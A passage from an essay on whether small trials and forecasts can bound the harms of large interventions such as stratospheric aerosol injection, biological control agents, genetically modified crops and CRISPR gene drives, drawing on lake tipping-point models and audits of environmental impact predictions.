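If the planner compares worst cases, spraying is better, because its worst figure is 20 per cent and the worst for doing nothing is 30. If an action must be no riskier than inaction under every model, spraying fails because of Model 2. If the risk must be below 1 per cent under every model, neither option passes. The rule "Act only if every plausible model permits it" is therefore incomplete until somebody chooses the comparison. The second rule favours whatever happens by default, which is hard to defend when the default is itself a large change.

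### If the action has no precedent

A sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events, which large interventions usually are. Such an agent would not build the first dam on a river or be the first to spray particles into the upper atmosphere. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to verify plans for altering the climate, but a planner who strictly followed Cohen and Hutter's rule would reject every such plan.

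The rule's strictness depends on how people describe the action. Any action is new if described in enough detail, since nobody has ever crossed a road at exactly this moment in exactly this weather, but almost none is new if the description is vague enough. Volcanoes have put reflective particles into the upper atmosphere many times, but none in recorded history has kept a steady layer there for fifty years. The theorem accounts for the level of detail through c_E. Under a prior that favours simple theories, events that take a very long description get so little weight that the agent can ignore them, while "the layer lasts for more than ten years" is short enough to count. How much detail matters then depends on β, which the mathematics does not fix.

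The rule allows something new only if the mentor does it first. Once the mentor has caused an event, it has a precedent, and the agent may cause it again. For a first attempt to cool the planet, the mentor would be whoever approved the plan, and the theorem does not protect against their mistakes.

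## Whether small trials show what a full-scale project will do

Whoever approves a first attempt to cool the planet can start with a small trial. The case for doing so assumes that a trial behaves like the whole project in miniature. Sceptics reply that some effects appear only at full scale, and that many systems have thresholds, levels of pressure beyond which they change abruptly to a different state. In a shallow lake, for example, a series of trials could succeed until one pushes the lake past a threshold and does damage.

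### A lake that jumps

Fertiliser and sewage carry phosphorus into a lake, where it feeds algae. Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, describe what follows. The algae block the light, the plants on the bottom die, and the water fleas that lived among the plants and ate algae disappear too. The murky water then helps to keep itself murky. With one of its parameters set to 0.52, their equation for this process is

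dx/dt = a − 0.52x + x²/(1 + x²)

Here *x* is the amount of phosphorus in the algae, *a* is the inflow from the land, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. The term 0.52x is the phosphorus that sinks or washes out. The last term is the phosphorus that the lake recycles, which is tiny in clear water, rises steeply as *x* grows, and then levels off. The units are arbitrary. The lake settles at a value of *x* where inflow and recycling together equal losses.

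| Inflow | Level at which a clear lake settles | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 7.2 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 3.1 |

Suppose a town raises the inflow in steps and measures the lake after each one. A straight line through the results for inflows of 0.05 and 0.07 predicts a level of about 0.29 at an inflow of 0.08. The level actually climbs to about 1.44, five times as high, because just past an inflow of 0.0735 there is no longer any low level at which losses can balance gains.

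Returning the inflow to 0.07 does not undo the jump, because at that inflow the lake can settle at either 0.24 or 1.42, and it stays at whichever level it is already near. The water clears only when the inflow falls below about 0.02, a cut of nearly three-quarters from the threshold. Ecologists call this dependence on history hysteresis.

The severity of the mistake depends on the number 0.52. If it were 0.6, as Mäler and colleagues assume, the lake would jump at an inflow of 0.1021 and recover below 0.0898. If it were above about 0.65, the lake would never jump. At 0.5 or less, a murky lake would stay murky even if the inflow stopped completely. In a trial at an inflow of 0.02, the lake would settle at 0.042 if the number were 0.52 and at 0.045 if it were 0.49, so a small measurement error could hide whether the town could restore the lake.

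A trial can also be too short. If the town raises the inflow from 0.07 to 0.074, the lake crosses the threshold, but after 50 units of time its level has risen only from 0.24 to about 0.30, much as the earlier trials would suggest. The level takes about 155 units to reach 0.40, then fewer than 30 more to pass 1. The town can still save the lake by returning the inflow to 0.07 before the level passes 0.40. Small steps would work here if the town kept monitoring the level and responded to a slow rise, but not if it took 50 units without a sharp rise as proof of safety.

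Some real lakes behave this way. In Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, the underwater plants vanished in the late 1960s when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and they returned only after it fell below 0.10. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues report that a shallow lake often clears at a lower inflow than the one that made it murky. But in 2023 the ecologist Thomas Davidson and colleagues examined records from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found no sign that the lakes fell into two separate states. Such jumps may be rarer than the model's fame suggests.

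Abrupt changes are not always hard to reverse. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, point out that water freezes abruptly but melts again when heated.

### Warnings before a jump

The last column of the table shows that a clear lake recovers more slowly from disturbances as the inflow approaches the threshold of 0.0735. At 0.073, a disturbance takes about 20 time units to shrink by half. This slowing should make successive measurements in monitoring records more similar and their fluctuations larger. A planner could look for these signs of an approaching threshold without knowing where it is.

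The best evidence comes from experiments on whole lakes. In 2011 Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported that they had added predatory fish to a lake in Michigan over three years to upset its food web. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment in the same lake, Michael Pace and colleagues added nutrients until warning signs appeared, then stopped, and the growing algal bloom receded. A second lake, where they kept adding nutrients, had a prolonged bloom. Small-step management worked in this experiment as its defenders describe, with frequent measurements and a cause that the experimenters could stop.

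Ordinary monitoring has done much worse. In 2023, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested warning methods on plankton records from several lakes. They found few jumps of the kind in the equation, and most of the methods did no better than chance. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings had already pointed out that researchers often tested the signals on systems chosen because they had collapsed. This is a reason to distrust earlier successes, because a system that jumps by chance can show the same signs just beforehand, even if it was nowhere near a threshold.

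Chance shocks also make prediction harder. At an inflow of 0.07, a storm that adds about 0.17 to a clear lake will tip it into the murky state even if the average inflow stays the same. A lake that recovers quickly from small disturbances may still not withstand large ones. In a similar model in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* (2015), the clear lake recovers from small disturbances faster than the murky one, but it takes a smaller shock to change its state (0.43, compared with 0.52 for the murky lake).

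Whether a system gives warning before it collapses also depends on how varied its parts are. Krueger and colleagues describe models of a bundle of fibres under a growing load. If the fibres all have the same strength, the first breaks can bring down the whole bundle without warning. If their strengths vary moderately, fibres break in growing bursts before the bundle collapses. If they vary greatly, the damage builds up gradually and there is no single threshold. The absence of warning signs is therefore weak evidence that the next step is safe, though their presence is a good reason to stop.

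### How often predictions turn out right

Cases such as lakes that change abruptly and toads that spread are memorable because they went badly, so lists of them are a poor guide to how often projects surprise people. If 20 of 1,000 projects end in disaster, and historians write about 15 of those and 5 of the other 980, three-quarters of the projects they cover will be disasters, although the true share is 2 per cent. Famous failures can show how a plan goes wrong, but estimating how often plans go wrong requires a sample of projects chosen without regard to their outcome.

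Environmental impact statements make it possible to compare forecasts with outcomes. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to publish predictions before large projects, and many other countries have copied the idea. In the 1980s Paul Culhane's research team took 29 American statements containing 1,105 forecasts and compared 239 of the predicted effects with what happened. Only 65 were clearly close to the forecast, and 15 were clearly inconsistent with it. Another 64 counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, one statement said that local schools had the capacity for a housing project's children, which would have been true whether enrolment fell or doubled.

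The failures often came from outside the project. Engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. The number of large tankers fell instead, because the power station that had received most of them closed.

The team found only three effects that nobody had anticipated, one of them harmful. This is some of the best evidence against deep scepticism about ordinary projects, but it is limited because the team looked for surprises by interviewing people who knew the projects, usually within about ten years. That method would probably have missed the cane toads' effect on lizards.

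Later audits produced a similar mixture:

- In the first national audit, Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, considered only predictions that were numerical and testable. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent. It was 33 per cent where the impact proved worse than predicted and 53 per cent where it did not.
- Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check 488, of which 79 per cent were accurate or nearly so.
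- At 25 American metal mines, Maest and Kuipers, in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*, found that 76 per cent had polluted water beyond the permitted limits. Most of the forecasts had overestimated how well protective measures would work.
- Ferrer, De Lucas and colleagues, in *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms*, compared 53 assessments with bird deaths at 20 completed wind farms. The predicted risk had no clear relationship to the number of birds killed. The assessors had assumed that deaths rise in proportion to the number of birds seen.
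- Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Years late and millions short*, checked the promised benefits of three Canadian coal mines. The mines produced 59 per cent of the forecast jobs and 34 per cent of the forecast tax revenue.

The British figure is less reassuring when the unchecked predictions are included. Of all 865 predictions, about 44 per cent proved roughly right, 12 per cent proved wrong, and nobody could check the remaining 44 per cent. Where the audits show the direction of the errors, forecasters tend to understate the harm and overstate the benefits, perhaps because developers usually pay for the forecasts.

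These results come from roads, dams and mines, which people have built many times. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, also reviewed the literature and concluded that such checks were not widespread. An intervention without precedent should do worse on them than these projects, and planners cannot compensate by averaging results across planets because there is only one.

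### Cooling the planet with reflective particles

The most widely studied proposal for cooling the planet is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflect some sunlight back into space. The droplets usually stay there for 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of the research organisation Reflective. Similar particles in the lower atmosphere fall out within weeks.

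The stratosphere always contains some sulphate, and large volcanic eruptions add enough to cool the Earth until the particles fall out (Rasch 2008). The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. In 1992 the planet was about 0.5°C cooler and the Asian summer monsoon was much weaker. The ozone layer also thinned.

Enough sulphur would almost certainly cool the planet. But the Pinatubo eruption was a single burst, and its cloud fell out before the oceans had fully responded, whereas a cooling scheme would have to maintain its cloud for decades. New sulphur would then settle on existing droplets and make them larger. Larger droplets reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner, so each extra tonne would cool the planet less.

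Researchers use climate models to study what an eruption cannot show. In 2013 Ben Kravitz and colleagues compared 12 models in which dimmer sunlight offset a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. The models consistently showed that dimming could cancel most of the average warming and save nearly all the Arctic sea ice that would otherwise melt, but would not fully restore the preindustrial climate. On average, the tropics ended up 0.3°C cooler than before industrialisation and the poles 0.8°C warmer, and some tropical regions had less rain.

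There is less agreement about how much sulphur a given amount of cooling requires and what happens in particular places. Roberts mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the particles. Geo.tv's *Scientists warn of new risks linked to plan to dim the Sun* (2026) gives an estimate that 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide would cool the planet by 0.6 to 1°C.

Effects can also grow out of proportion to the dose. BGR's *Study Shows That Launching Anti-Solar Spray Into Space Might Solve Heat Waves* describes simulations of marine heatwaves, periods when the sea is unusually warm. Spraying about 10 million tonnes of particles a year reduced the heatwaves' intensity by 25 per cent, and spraying about 20 million tonnes reduced it by 75 per cent. A trial at the lower dose would have made the scheme look less useful than it was at the higher dose. Most of the particles ended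 up in the Southern Hemisphere, where their wider effects are unclear.

### What happens if the spraying stops

A small release of sunlight-reflecting particles is easy to reverse because the particles fall out of the air by themselves. If they stay up for a year on average, about 37 per cent remain after one year and 5 per cent after three. At full scale, this short lifetime becomes a danger. If a war or a financial collapse ended the flights that release the particles while a scheme was offsetting 1°C of warming, the greenhouse gases would remain. In climate models, much of the offset warming then returns within about a decade, several times faster than the planet is warming now. Plants, animals and farmers would have far less time to adapt.

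Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is easy to exaggerate. Operators would have some months to resume spraying before temperatures rose much, and several countries could keep spare aircraft. Stopping a scheme that offset only a little warming would also do less damage, and operators could phase a scheme out over decades. These precautions are plausible, but they depend on institutions lasting as long as the scheme does, which no outdoor trial can test.

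### Whether a test can be smaller than the project

The climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in 2010 that testing the climate's response to stratospheric particles would effectively require full deployment. They accepted that an aircraft could test nozzles and track a plume for minutes or hours. But droplets grow to their eventual size only inside an existing cloud, which winds would spread across much of the planet.

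The other obstacle is the weather. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a tenth or less of Pinatubo's output, and nobody could separate their effect on the climate from natural variation. The weaker the test, the longer it has to run. Suppose planners accept an effect as real when it is three times its standard error. If σ is the natural variation from year to year and *s* is the size of the effect, the number of independent years they need is

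n = 9σ² ÷ s²

If temperature naturally varies by 0.1°C, planners can detect a cooling of 0.1°C in 9 years, but they need 36 years to detect a cooling of 0.05°C. If a region's rainfall varies by 10 per cent from year to year, they need 225 years to detect a 2 per cent change. To produce a detectable change in 9 years, the trial would have to alter rainfall by 10 per cent, which might ruin the farmers it was supposed to protect before the 9 years are up.

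Robock and colleagues thought that injecting 5 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every four years, would have a measurable effect. But in their simulations, that amount also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than 2 billion people. Stopping the test would also be difficult, because temperatures would rebound harmfully and the industry built around the test would lobby to continue it.

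MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) were more hopeful in *Can we test geoengineering?*. They used a climate model to work out how strong and how long a test would need to be, and found that a deployment below full scale could provide meaningful results within a decade. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because both have in mind particles spread around the globe for years, which one group calls a test and the other regards as a form of deployment. A decade might be enough to measure the average cooling, but it would not be enough to detect a small change in one country's rain.

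Some supporters would treat deployment itself as a series of trials. In 2015 David Keith and Douglas MacMartin proposed a temporary, moderate scheme that would start near zero and grow slowly, with the aim of halving the rate of warming. Operators would measure the climate and adjust the spraying as they went. In simulations published in 2017, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues released sulphur dioxide at four latitudes and changed the amounts each year to hold three temperature targets for the global average and the differences between regions.

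Adjustment of this kind can correct a large error. Suppose operators want 0.5°C of cooling and believe that each million tonnes a year provides 0.1°C, when it really provides 0.05°C. They start with 5 million tonnes a year and get 0.25°C. To supply the missing 0.25°C, they add 2.5 million tonnes a year, which brings the cooling to 0.375°C. Repeating this step brings it to 0.44°C, then 0.47°C, and eventually to the target, even though they never learn the true figure.

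This deals well with uncertainty about how much sulphur to use. But the operators correct only what they measure quickly. Under their rule, they would keep adding sulphur as the monsoon weakened, unless rainfall was one of the targets. If temperature responded slowly, they could also overshoot by adding more before the last change had taken effect. As with the lake, a steady run of good results would not show that a threshold was close.

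### An unplanned test at sea

In January 2020, new international rules cut the permitted sulphur in most ships' fuel from 3.5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Ships' exhaust had been leaving bright trails in low clouds over the oceans, and satellites soon recorded fewer of these trails. In effect, the shipping industry had stopped a small, accidental cooling scheme on a known date. The change cut ships' sulphur pollution by about 80 per cent, which is far more sulphur than any research group could release.

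Scientists still disagree about how much warming followed. Andrew Gettelman and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the rules had added 0.12 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Tianle Yuan and colleagues put the figure at 0.2 watts over the oceans, or about 0.14 averaged over the whole planet. In 2025 James Hansen and colleagues argued for about 0.5, four times the lowest estimate.

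The effect was hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. The pandemic reduced traffic and industry, a volcano in Tonga put water vapour into the stratosphere in 2022, and a natural warming of the Pacific began in 2023. A planned trial could do better by switching the spraying on and off on a schedule that no natural event would match. The fuel rules also affected low clouds, which behave differently from a stratospheric haze. Even so, the episode suggests that the main effect of a sudden global change can remain uncertain by a factor of four for at least five years.

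### Experiments, companies and assessments in late 2026

As of August 2026, nobody had used stratospheric aerosols to cool the planet, according to BGR. Outdoor research had hardly begun. *Блокиране на слънцето*, a Bulgarian article from bglobal.bg on private investment in the field, counts two small outdoor releases since 2008, one in Russia and one in Britain. Public opposition led universities to cancel others planned for Britain and Sweden. An American company, Make Sunsets, has sold "cooling credits" to pay for releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide, but it has released far too little of the gas to affect the climate.

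The start-up Stardust Solutions announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million, after an earlier $15 million. It plans to use a particle other than sulphate, which it says would avoid ozone loss and acid rain, and it hoped to begin outdoor experiments in 2026. A new particle might be safer, but the evidence from volcanoes would not apply to it. bglobal.bg reports that the company had not disclosed what the particle was. Until it does, outside scientists cannot check it for flaws that the company's staff may have missed.

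Official bodies have been cautious about solar geoengineering. In 2021 the American National Academies recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. In December 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers called for a moratorium on deployment across the European Union. The British agency ARIA announced about £57 million in May 2025 for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments. Tennessee and Florida have banned the practice.

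Scientists have become more willing to discuss the technology. One scientist interviewed in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) said the subject had been "pretty taboo for a long time". Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that governments and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage, and that regulation is falling behind. The case for small steps depends on being able to stop after a bad result, and such rivalry would make stopping harder.

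### Which questions a small trial can answer

Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out what each stage of research might teach. The first stage is two to three years of work on existing evidence. Small outdoor experiments would then test how droplets form and grow, taking four to eight years and costing $70 million to $150 million. Reflective estimates that they would remove about 25 per cent of the uncertainty about how well the particles cool the planet. Larger experiments would track the particles around the globe. These would take up to 11 years, cost $270 million to $1.14 billion, and reduce that uncertainty by about 66 per cent.

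These answers are directly relevant to the factor-of-two disagreement. A release too small to change the weather can show whether the nozzles work, what size the first droplets are and how they react with the surrounding air. A larger release can show where winds carry the droplets. Each of these processes happens at the scale of the trial, so the results should hold at full scale if conditions are similar.

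The percentages refer only to cooling. Reflective doesn't ask whether unexpected effects are emerging until its last stage, when cooling has already begun. It lists the responses of monsoons, ice sheets and the Atlantic's main system of currents as separate studies of three to five years each, because no small release could push any of them far enough to measure. If any of these systems has a threshold like the lake's, researchers would have to infer it from models or the distant past, or discover it by crossing it.

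Some dangers can be found without releasing any particles, if someone thinks to look for them. In July 2026, Geo.tv reported a warning from Robock's group that airline passengers could breathe hazardous amounts of sulphur from the particle cloud. Scientists had already studied the proposal for decades. Engineers can now measure how much sulphur would get into a cabin and test whether filters would remove it, without spraying anything into the stratosphere.

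## Whether the effects of a released organism can be predicted and stopped

Sulphate droplets fall out of the air by themselves, but organisms can breed, so releasing fewer of them does not limit how many there will eventually be. If each animal leaves an average of 0.9 successors, a release of 100 will produce about 900 descendants before the line dies out. If each leaves an average of 1.1, only food, space and enemies limit the number of descendants.

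A small release can still die out early by chance, because a founder may die before it breeds. In a standard model, a founder that leaves 1.1 successors on average has about an 18 per cent chance of starting a line that lasts. With 15 founders, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 per cent.

Bounding the harm therefore requires either bounding the spread or having good evidence that the organism will do little damage wherever it goes. The longest record of such predictions comes from biological control, in which people have released thousands of species to control weeds and pests.

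### The record of biological control

The cane toad is the most famous agent of this kind, but it is unusual because it eats almost any animal it can swallow. Most agents are insects with much narrower diets. In *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, Suckling and Sforza (2014) reviewed 512 agents released against weeds by May 2012 and graded their damage to other plants on a five-step scale from "minimal" to "massive". Only 43 agents had any recorded effect on other plants, and only four of these, or 0.8 per cent of all the agents, reduced plant populations.

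Two of the four did most of the harm. One was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, a South American moth that had cleared weedy cacti from Australia. People released it on Caribbean islands in 1957, and it later reached Florida, where it now threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America. The other was a weevil released in North America in 1969 to eat the seeds of weedy thistles, but it also ate the seeds of native thistles.

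The rate of 0.8 per cent is probably too low. In New Zealand, about 36 per cent of agents released against weeds never established, and an insect that dies out cannot do lasting damage. If the same share failed elsewhere, about 328 agents survived, and the four harmful ones make up 1.2 per cent of them. Suckling and Sforza also acknowledge that most programmes did not study the effects after release. If researchers properly studied only one agent in five, and the rest were no safer, the true rate would be about 4 per cent. Suckling and Sforza argue that a collapsing plant population would probably attract attention, which is plausible for a showy cactus but less so for an obscure herb.

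The record for agents released against insects is harder to interpret. In *Exotic biological control agents*, Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016) report that 16 per cent of 313 parasitoids (insects whose young grow inside other insects and kill them) brought to North America attacked species other than their targets. In Hawaii, 22 per cent of 243 agents did. A worldwide review found measured harm to native wildlife from only eight of the more than 2,000 agents released. But Hajek and colleagues say hardly anyone has done the fieldwork needed to tell whether such attacks are occasional or cause populations to decline. It may be too late to find out for old releases, because nobody counted the native insects beforehand.

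The risk of harm depends heavily on the type of organism released. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* (van Lenteren and Bueno, 2026) covers 1,099 natural enemies used or tested in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its sources recorded no harm from any of the 338 foreign parasitoids. Of the 116 foreign predators, three had done harm: the cane toad, the Indian mongoose and the harlequin ladybird, all of which eat many kinds of prey. The toad and the mongoose were the only foreign vertebrates on the list. However, people rarely monitored releases for side effects until about 50 years ago, so the lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety.

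The benefits are also large. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* cites a count of 283 invasive insects and weeds that agents have at least partly controlled, compared with ten cases with harmful results.

### How testing changed the results

Before releasing an insect to control a weed, scientists now offer it a range of other plants to see which it will eat. Until about 1960, they either did no testing or checked only that the insect would spare crops. From 1961 to 1990 they increasingly tested close relatives of the weed, but usually chose plants from the weed's original home. They began routinely including plants native to the planned release area only around 1990.

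Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer (2019), in *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?*, compared these periods using 457 agents and 1,517 releases. They searched theses and unpublished reports, counted even brief damage, and found that 60 agents had attacked other plants. Between the first period and the last, the share of releases followed by such an attack fell from 14.8 to 5.3 per cent, and the share of agents that could live permanently on another plant fell from 12 to 1 per cent. Better tests probably explain part of the improvement, though regulators also became stricter about what they approved.

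Hinz and colleagues identified 132 cases of attack, and the evidence available before release had pointed to 70 of them. In 58 of the other 62, nobody had tested the plant that the insect went on to attack. Tests had wrongly indicated that the plant was safe in only four cases. In one, pollen from the weed landed on sunflowers and stimulated a beetle to eat them. In another, the moths released came from a different population than the moths tested.

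The tests were very reliable for the plants that scientists thought to include. Relatedness to the weed helped them choose which plants to test, because 76 per cent of the attacks were on plants in the same family, and most attacks on other plants were short-lived. This is a rare case in which people can use theory to decide where to look for harms they have not yet imagined.

The thistle weevil's damage to native American thistles came from a different kind of failure. European records already showed that the weevil fed on several groups of thistle, but scientists tested it on only one native American species because officials in the 1960s cared mainly about crops and pasture. Better prediction would have saved the native thistles only if officials had also valued them.

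Testing parasitoids is harder, since relatedness is a poorer guide to which insects they will attack. Even so, the parasitoids chosen for release have become more specialised. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) reports that half of the parasitoids introduced between 1985 and 1994 could attack a whole insect family or a wider group, compared with 12 per cent of those introduced between 2005 and 2015.

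Feeding tests do not detect effects that pass through other species. Gall flies released against knapweed in North America fed only on the knapweed but at first failed to control it. The flies became food for deer mice, whose numbers rose. Even a perfect test of the flies' diet would not have revealed this, because the rise resulted from how many flies there were.

Caution can also prevent useful releases. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues examined five insects that had controlled weeds in the United States. Tests before release had either predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overstated it, yet regulators would probably refuse all five today.

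### Genetically modified crops

Most crops need a farmer to survive, so a modified crop is less likely to spread by itself than an insect. Farmers have grown modified crops widely since 1996. In 2016 a committee of the American National Academies found no sound evidence that the approved crops were more dangerous to eat than other crops. It also found no conclusive evidence that they had damaged the environment, though it warned that slow changes are hard to trace to a cause. The committee did identify one serious problem, which was that insects and weeds had evolved resistance.

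Some crops make Bt proteins, which come from a soil bacterium and kill certain caterpillars and beetles. Scientists had foreseen that insects would become resistant to these proteins, so American regulators made farmers plant refuges of ordinary crops, where susceptible insects would survive and breed with any resistant ones. In 2023 Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed 73 combinations of pest, country and protein from the first 25 years. Resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 of them, while 30 showed no sign of resistance.

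Monsanto sold crops that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so it had the most to lose if weeds evolved resistance too. Its scientists argued in 1997 that this was unlikely, but other weed scientists disagreed. By 2000, resistant horseweed was growing in soya fields in Delaware.

Some of the most important side effects of genetically modified crops came from changes in what farmers sprayed. After a 1999 laboratory study, researchers worried that pollen from Bt maize would poison monarch butterfly caterpillars, but field studies soon found the danger negligible for the common varieties. Meanwhile, farmers were killing the milkweed that the caterpillars eat by spraying glyphosate over maize and soya that could survive it. John Pleasants and Karen Oberhauser estimated in 2013 that the Midwest had lost 58 per cent of its milkweed between 1999 and 2010. Scientists still dispute how much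 this contributed to the monarchs' decline. In northern China, farmers who grew Bt cotton sprayed less insecticide, and plant bugs that the insecticide used to kill became pests of cotton and fruit.

A field trial can also fail to contain the organism it is testing. In 2003 companies grew creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass modified to survive glyphosate, on trial fields in Oregon. The grass is a perennial with wild relatives. The trial showed how far its pollen would travel only because the pollen escaped, fertilising plants as far as 21 km away. Feral plants persisted in the state for years afterwards.

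### How a gene drive spreads

When a genetically modified crop plant crosses with an ordinary one, about half of the offspring inherit the new gene. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that more than half of the offspring inherit, usually because it uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. An animal that inherits a drive from one parent inherits an ordinary gene from the other. The drive cuts the ordinary gene, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. The animal then passes on the drive through almost all of its eggs or sperm.

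Let *q* be the drive's share of all copies of the gene, and *c* the chance that the copying succeeds. If animals mate at random, a fraction q² of them inherit two copies of the drive and 2q(1−q) inherit one. An animal with one copy passes it on with probability (1 + c)/2 instead of ½. If the drive does not reduce survival or breeding, its share in the next generation is

q′ = q² + 2q(1−q) × (1 + c)/2 = q + cq(1−q)

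If *c* is 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 per cent reaches 7 per cent after three generations, 22 per cent after five, 58 per cent after seven and 99 per cent after ten. Mosquitoes can complete ten generations in less than a year. If *c* is 0, the formula becomes q′ = q, so an ordinary gene that neither helps nor harms its carrier stays near 1 per cent.

A gene drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, give the condition for a rare drive to increase as f(1 + c) > 1, where *f* is the number of offspring carriers leave relative to other animals and *c* is the probability that the drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome. With *c* at 0.5, the drive would still spread if carriers had almost a third fewer offspring than other animals. Natural selection therefore cannot be relied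 on to remove a harmful drive, although it removes most harmful genes.

Modification drives change a trait, for instance by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, while suppression drives reduce the population. Researchers at Imperial College London built a suppression drive that disrupts *doublesex*, a gene female mosquitoes need to develop normally. A female with two disrupted copies cannot lay eggs. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues introduced the drive into two caged populations of the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, and both collapsed within 11 generations.

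Later tests used large cages designed to resemble natural conditions. NewsGhana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that the drive controlled mosquitoes in these cages over about a year. In December 2025 the same programme published results for a version that also makes most offspring male. This version eliminated caged populations without producing resistance.

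### What a cage can show about resistance

Resistance begins when a cell repairs the cut badly and leaves a small mutation instead of copying the drive. CRISPR no longer recognises the site, so the drive cannot cut it again. An earlier suppression drive failed in cages within about 25 generations because of resistance. The researchers chose *doublesex* partly because nearly every mutation at the cutting site disables the gene, so a female that inherits two mutated copies is sterile too.

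The cage experiments are good evidence that the method works, but they are too small to provide much evidence about rare mutations. Suppose a harmless resistant mutation arises in one mosquito in 10 million. A cage of 600 followed for 11 generations produces about 6,600 mosquitoes, so the chance that any of them has the mutation is less than 0.1 per cent. A wild population of a billion would produce about 100 such mosquitoes in every generation. Selection would strongly favour these mosquitoes because their daughters could still lay eggs.

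Resistance would reduce the drive's benefit but would not necessarily limit its spread. Noble and colleagues showed this in simulations of modification drives. They released 15 carriers into a population of 500, gave the carriers a 10 per cent disadvantage and assumed that resistant genes carried no disadvantage. The drive never took over completely, but it usually spread widely before resistant genes replaced it. Releasing only ten carriers was almost certain to start an invasion. The drive's average peak stayed below 10 per cent only if more than half of the population's genes were resistant at the start.

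The next simulation had five populations of 100 animals, with a gene drive released into one of them. With an average of one migrant every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to invade another population. Species that lay many eggs are somewhat less vulnerable, because most families leave no survivors. For malaria mosquitoes, releasing seven carriers was roughly equivalent to releasing one in the basic model.

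Noble and colleagues therefore warn that a supposedly contained field trial could spread to other populations. The size of the trial has almost no effect on how far a self-propagating drive spreads. Their conclusion does not apply directly to suppression drives, which may wipe out their carriers before any leave. They also left out local ecological details that might slow an invasion.

A gene drive that is harmless in one country could be disastrous in another. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) discusses New Zealand's plan to eliminate rats, stoats and possums by 2050. Possums are native to Australia, so a drive meant to remove them only from New Zealand could destroy the species if it spread to Australia.

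### Drives designed to stop

A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if it starts above a certain share of the population. The simplest example is a gene that does no harm to animals with two copies or none but halves the number of offspring of those with one. When the gene is rare, almost every animal that carries it has only one copy, so natural selection removes it. At 1 per cent, the gene's share roughly halves every generation. Above 50 per cent, the new gene takes over, because copies of the ordinary version are now more likely than copies of the new one to be in animals that carry one of each.

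*Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) models drives that can achieve a threshold in a different way. Each drive breaks an essential gene and carries a working replacement, so offspring that inherit the broken gene without the drive may die. These designs should also be less prone to resistance.

A threshold makes a release reversible as well as limited, because people can release enough ordinary animals to push the drive's share back below it. But in the simplest example, taking over a population of a million requires releasing more than a million carriers at once, where a self-propagating drive might need only ten. The drive can also cross the threshold in a neighbouring population if more than about 7 per cent of that population arrives from the converted one in each generation. The limit on harm therefore depends on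 migration staying low, and a storm or a lorry can carry more animals across.

Field evidence for the principle comes from *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insects and can stop *Aedes* mosquitoes from transmitting dengue. Infected females have an advantage that grows as the infection becomes more common, so the infection tends to spread only above a threshold frequency. In 2011 researchers released infected mosquitoes near Cairns, including at Gordonvale, where Mungomery had released his toads. The infection took over the local populations within months. In later releases in Cairns itself, it spread only 100 to 200 metres a year from two larger areas and declined in the smallest. *Harnessing Wolbachia cytoplasmic incompatibility alleles for confined gene drive* models an engineered drive based on genes from the bacterium.

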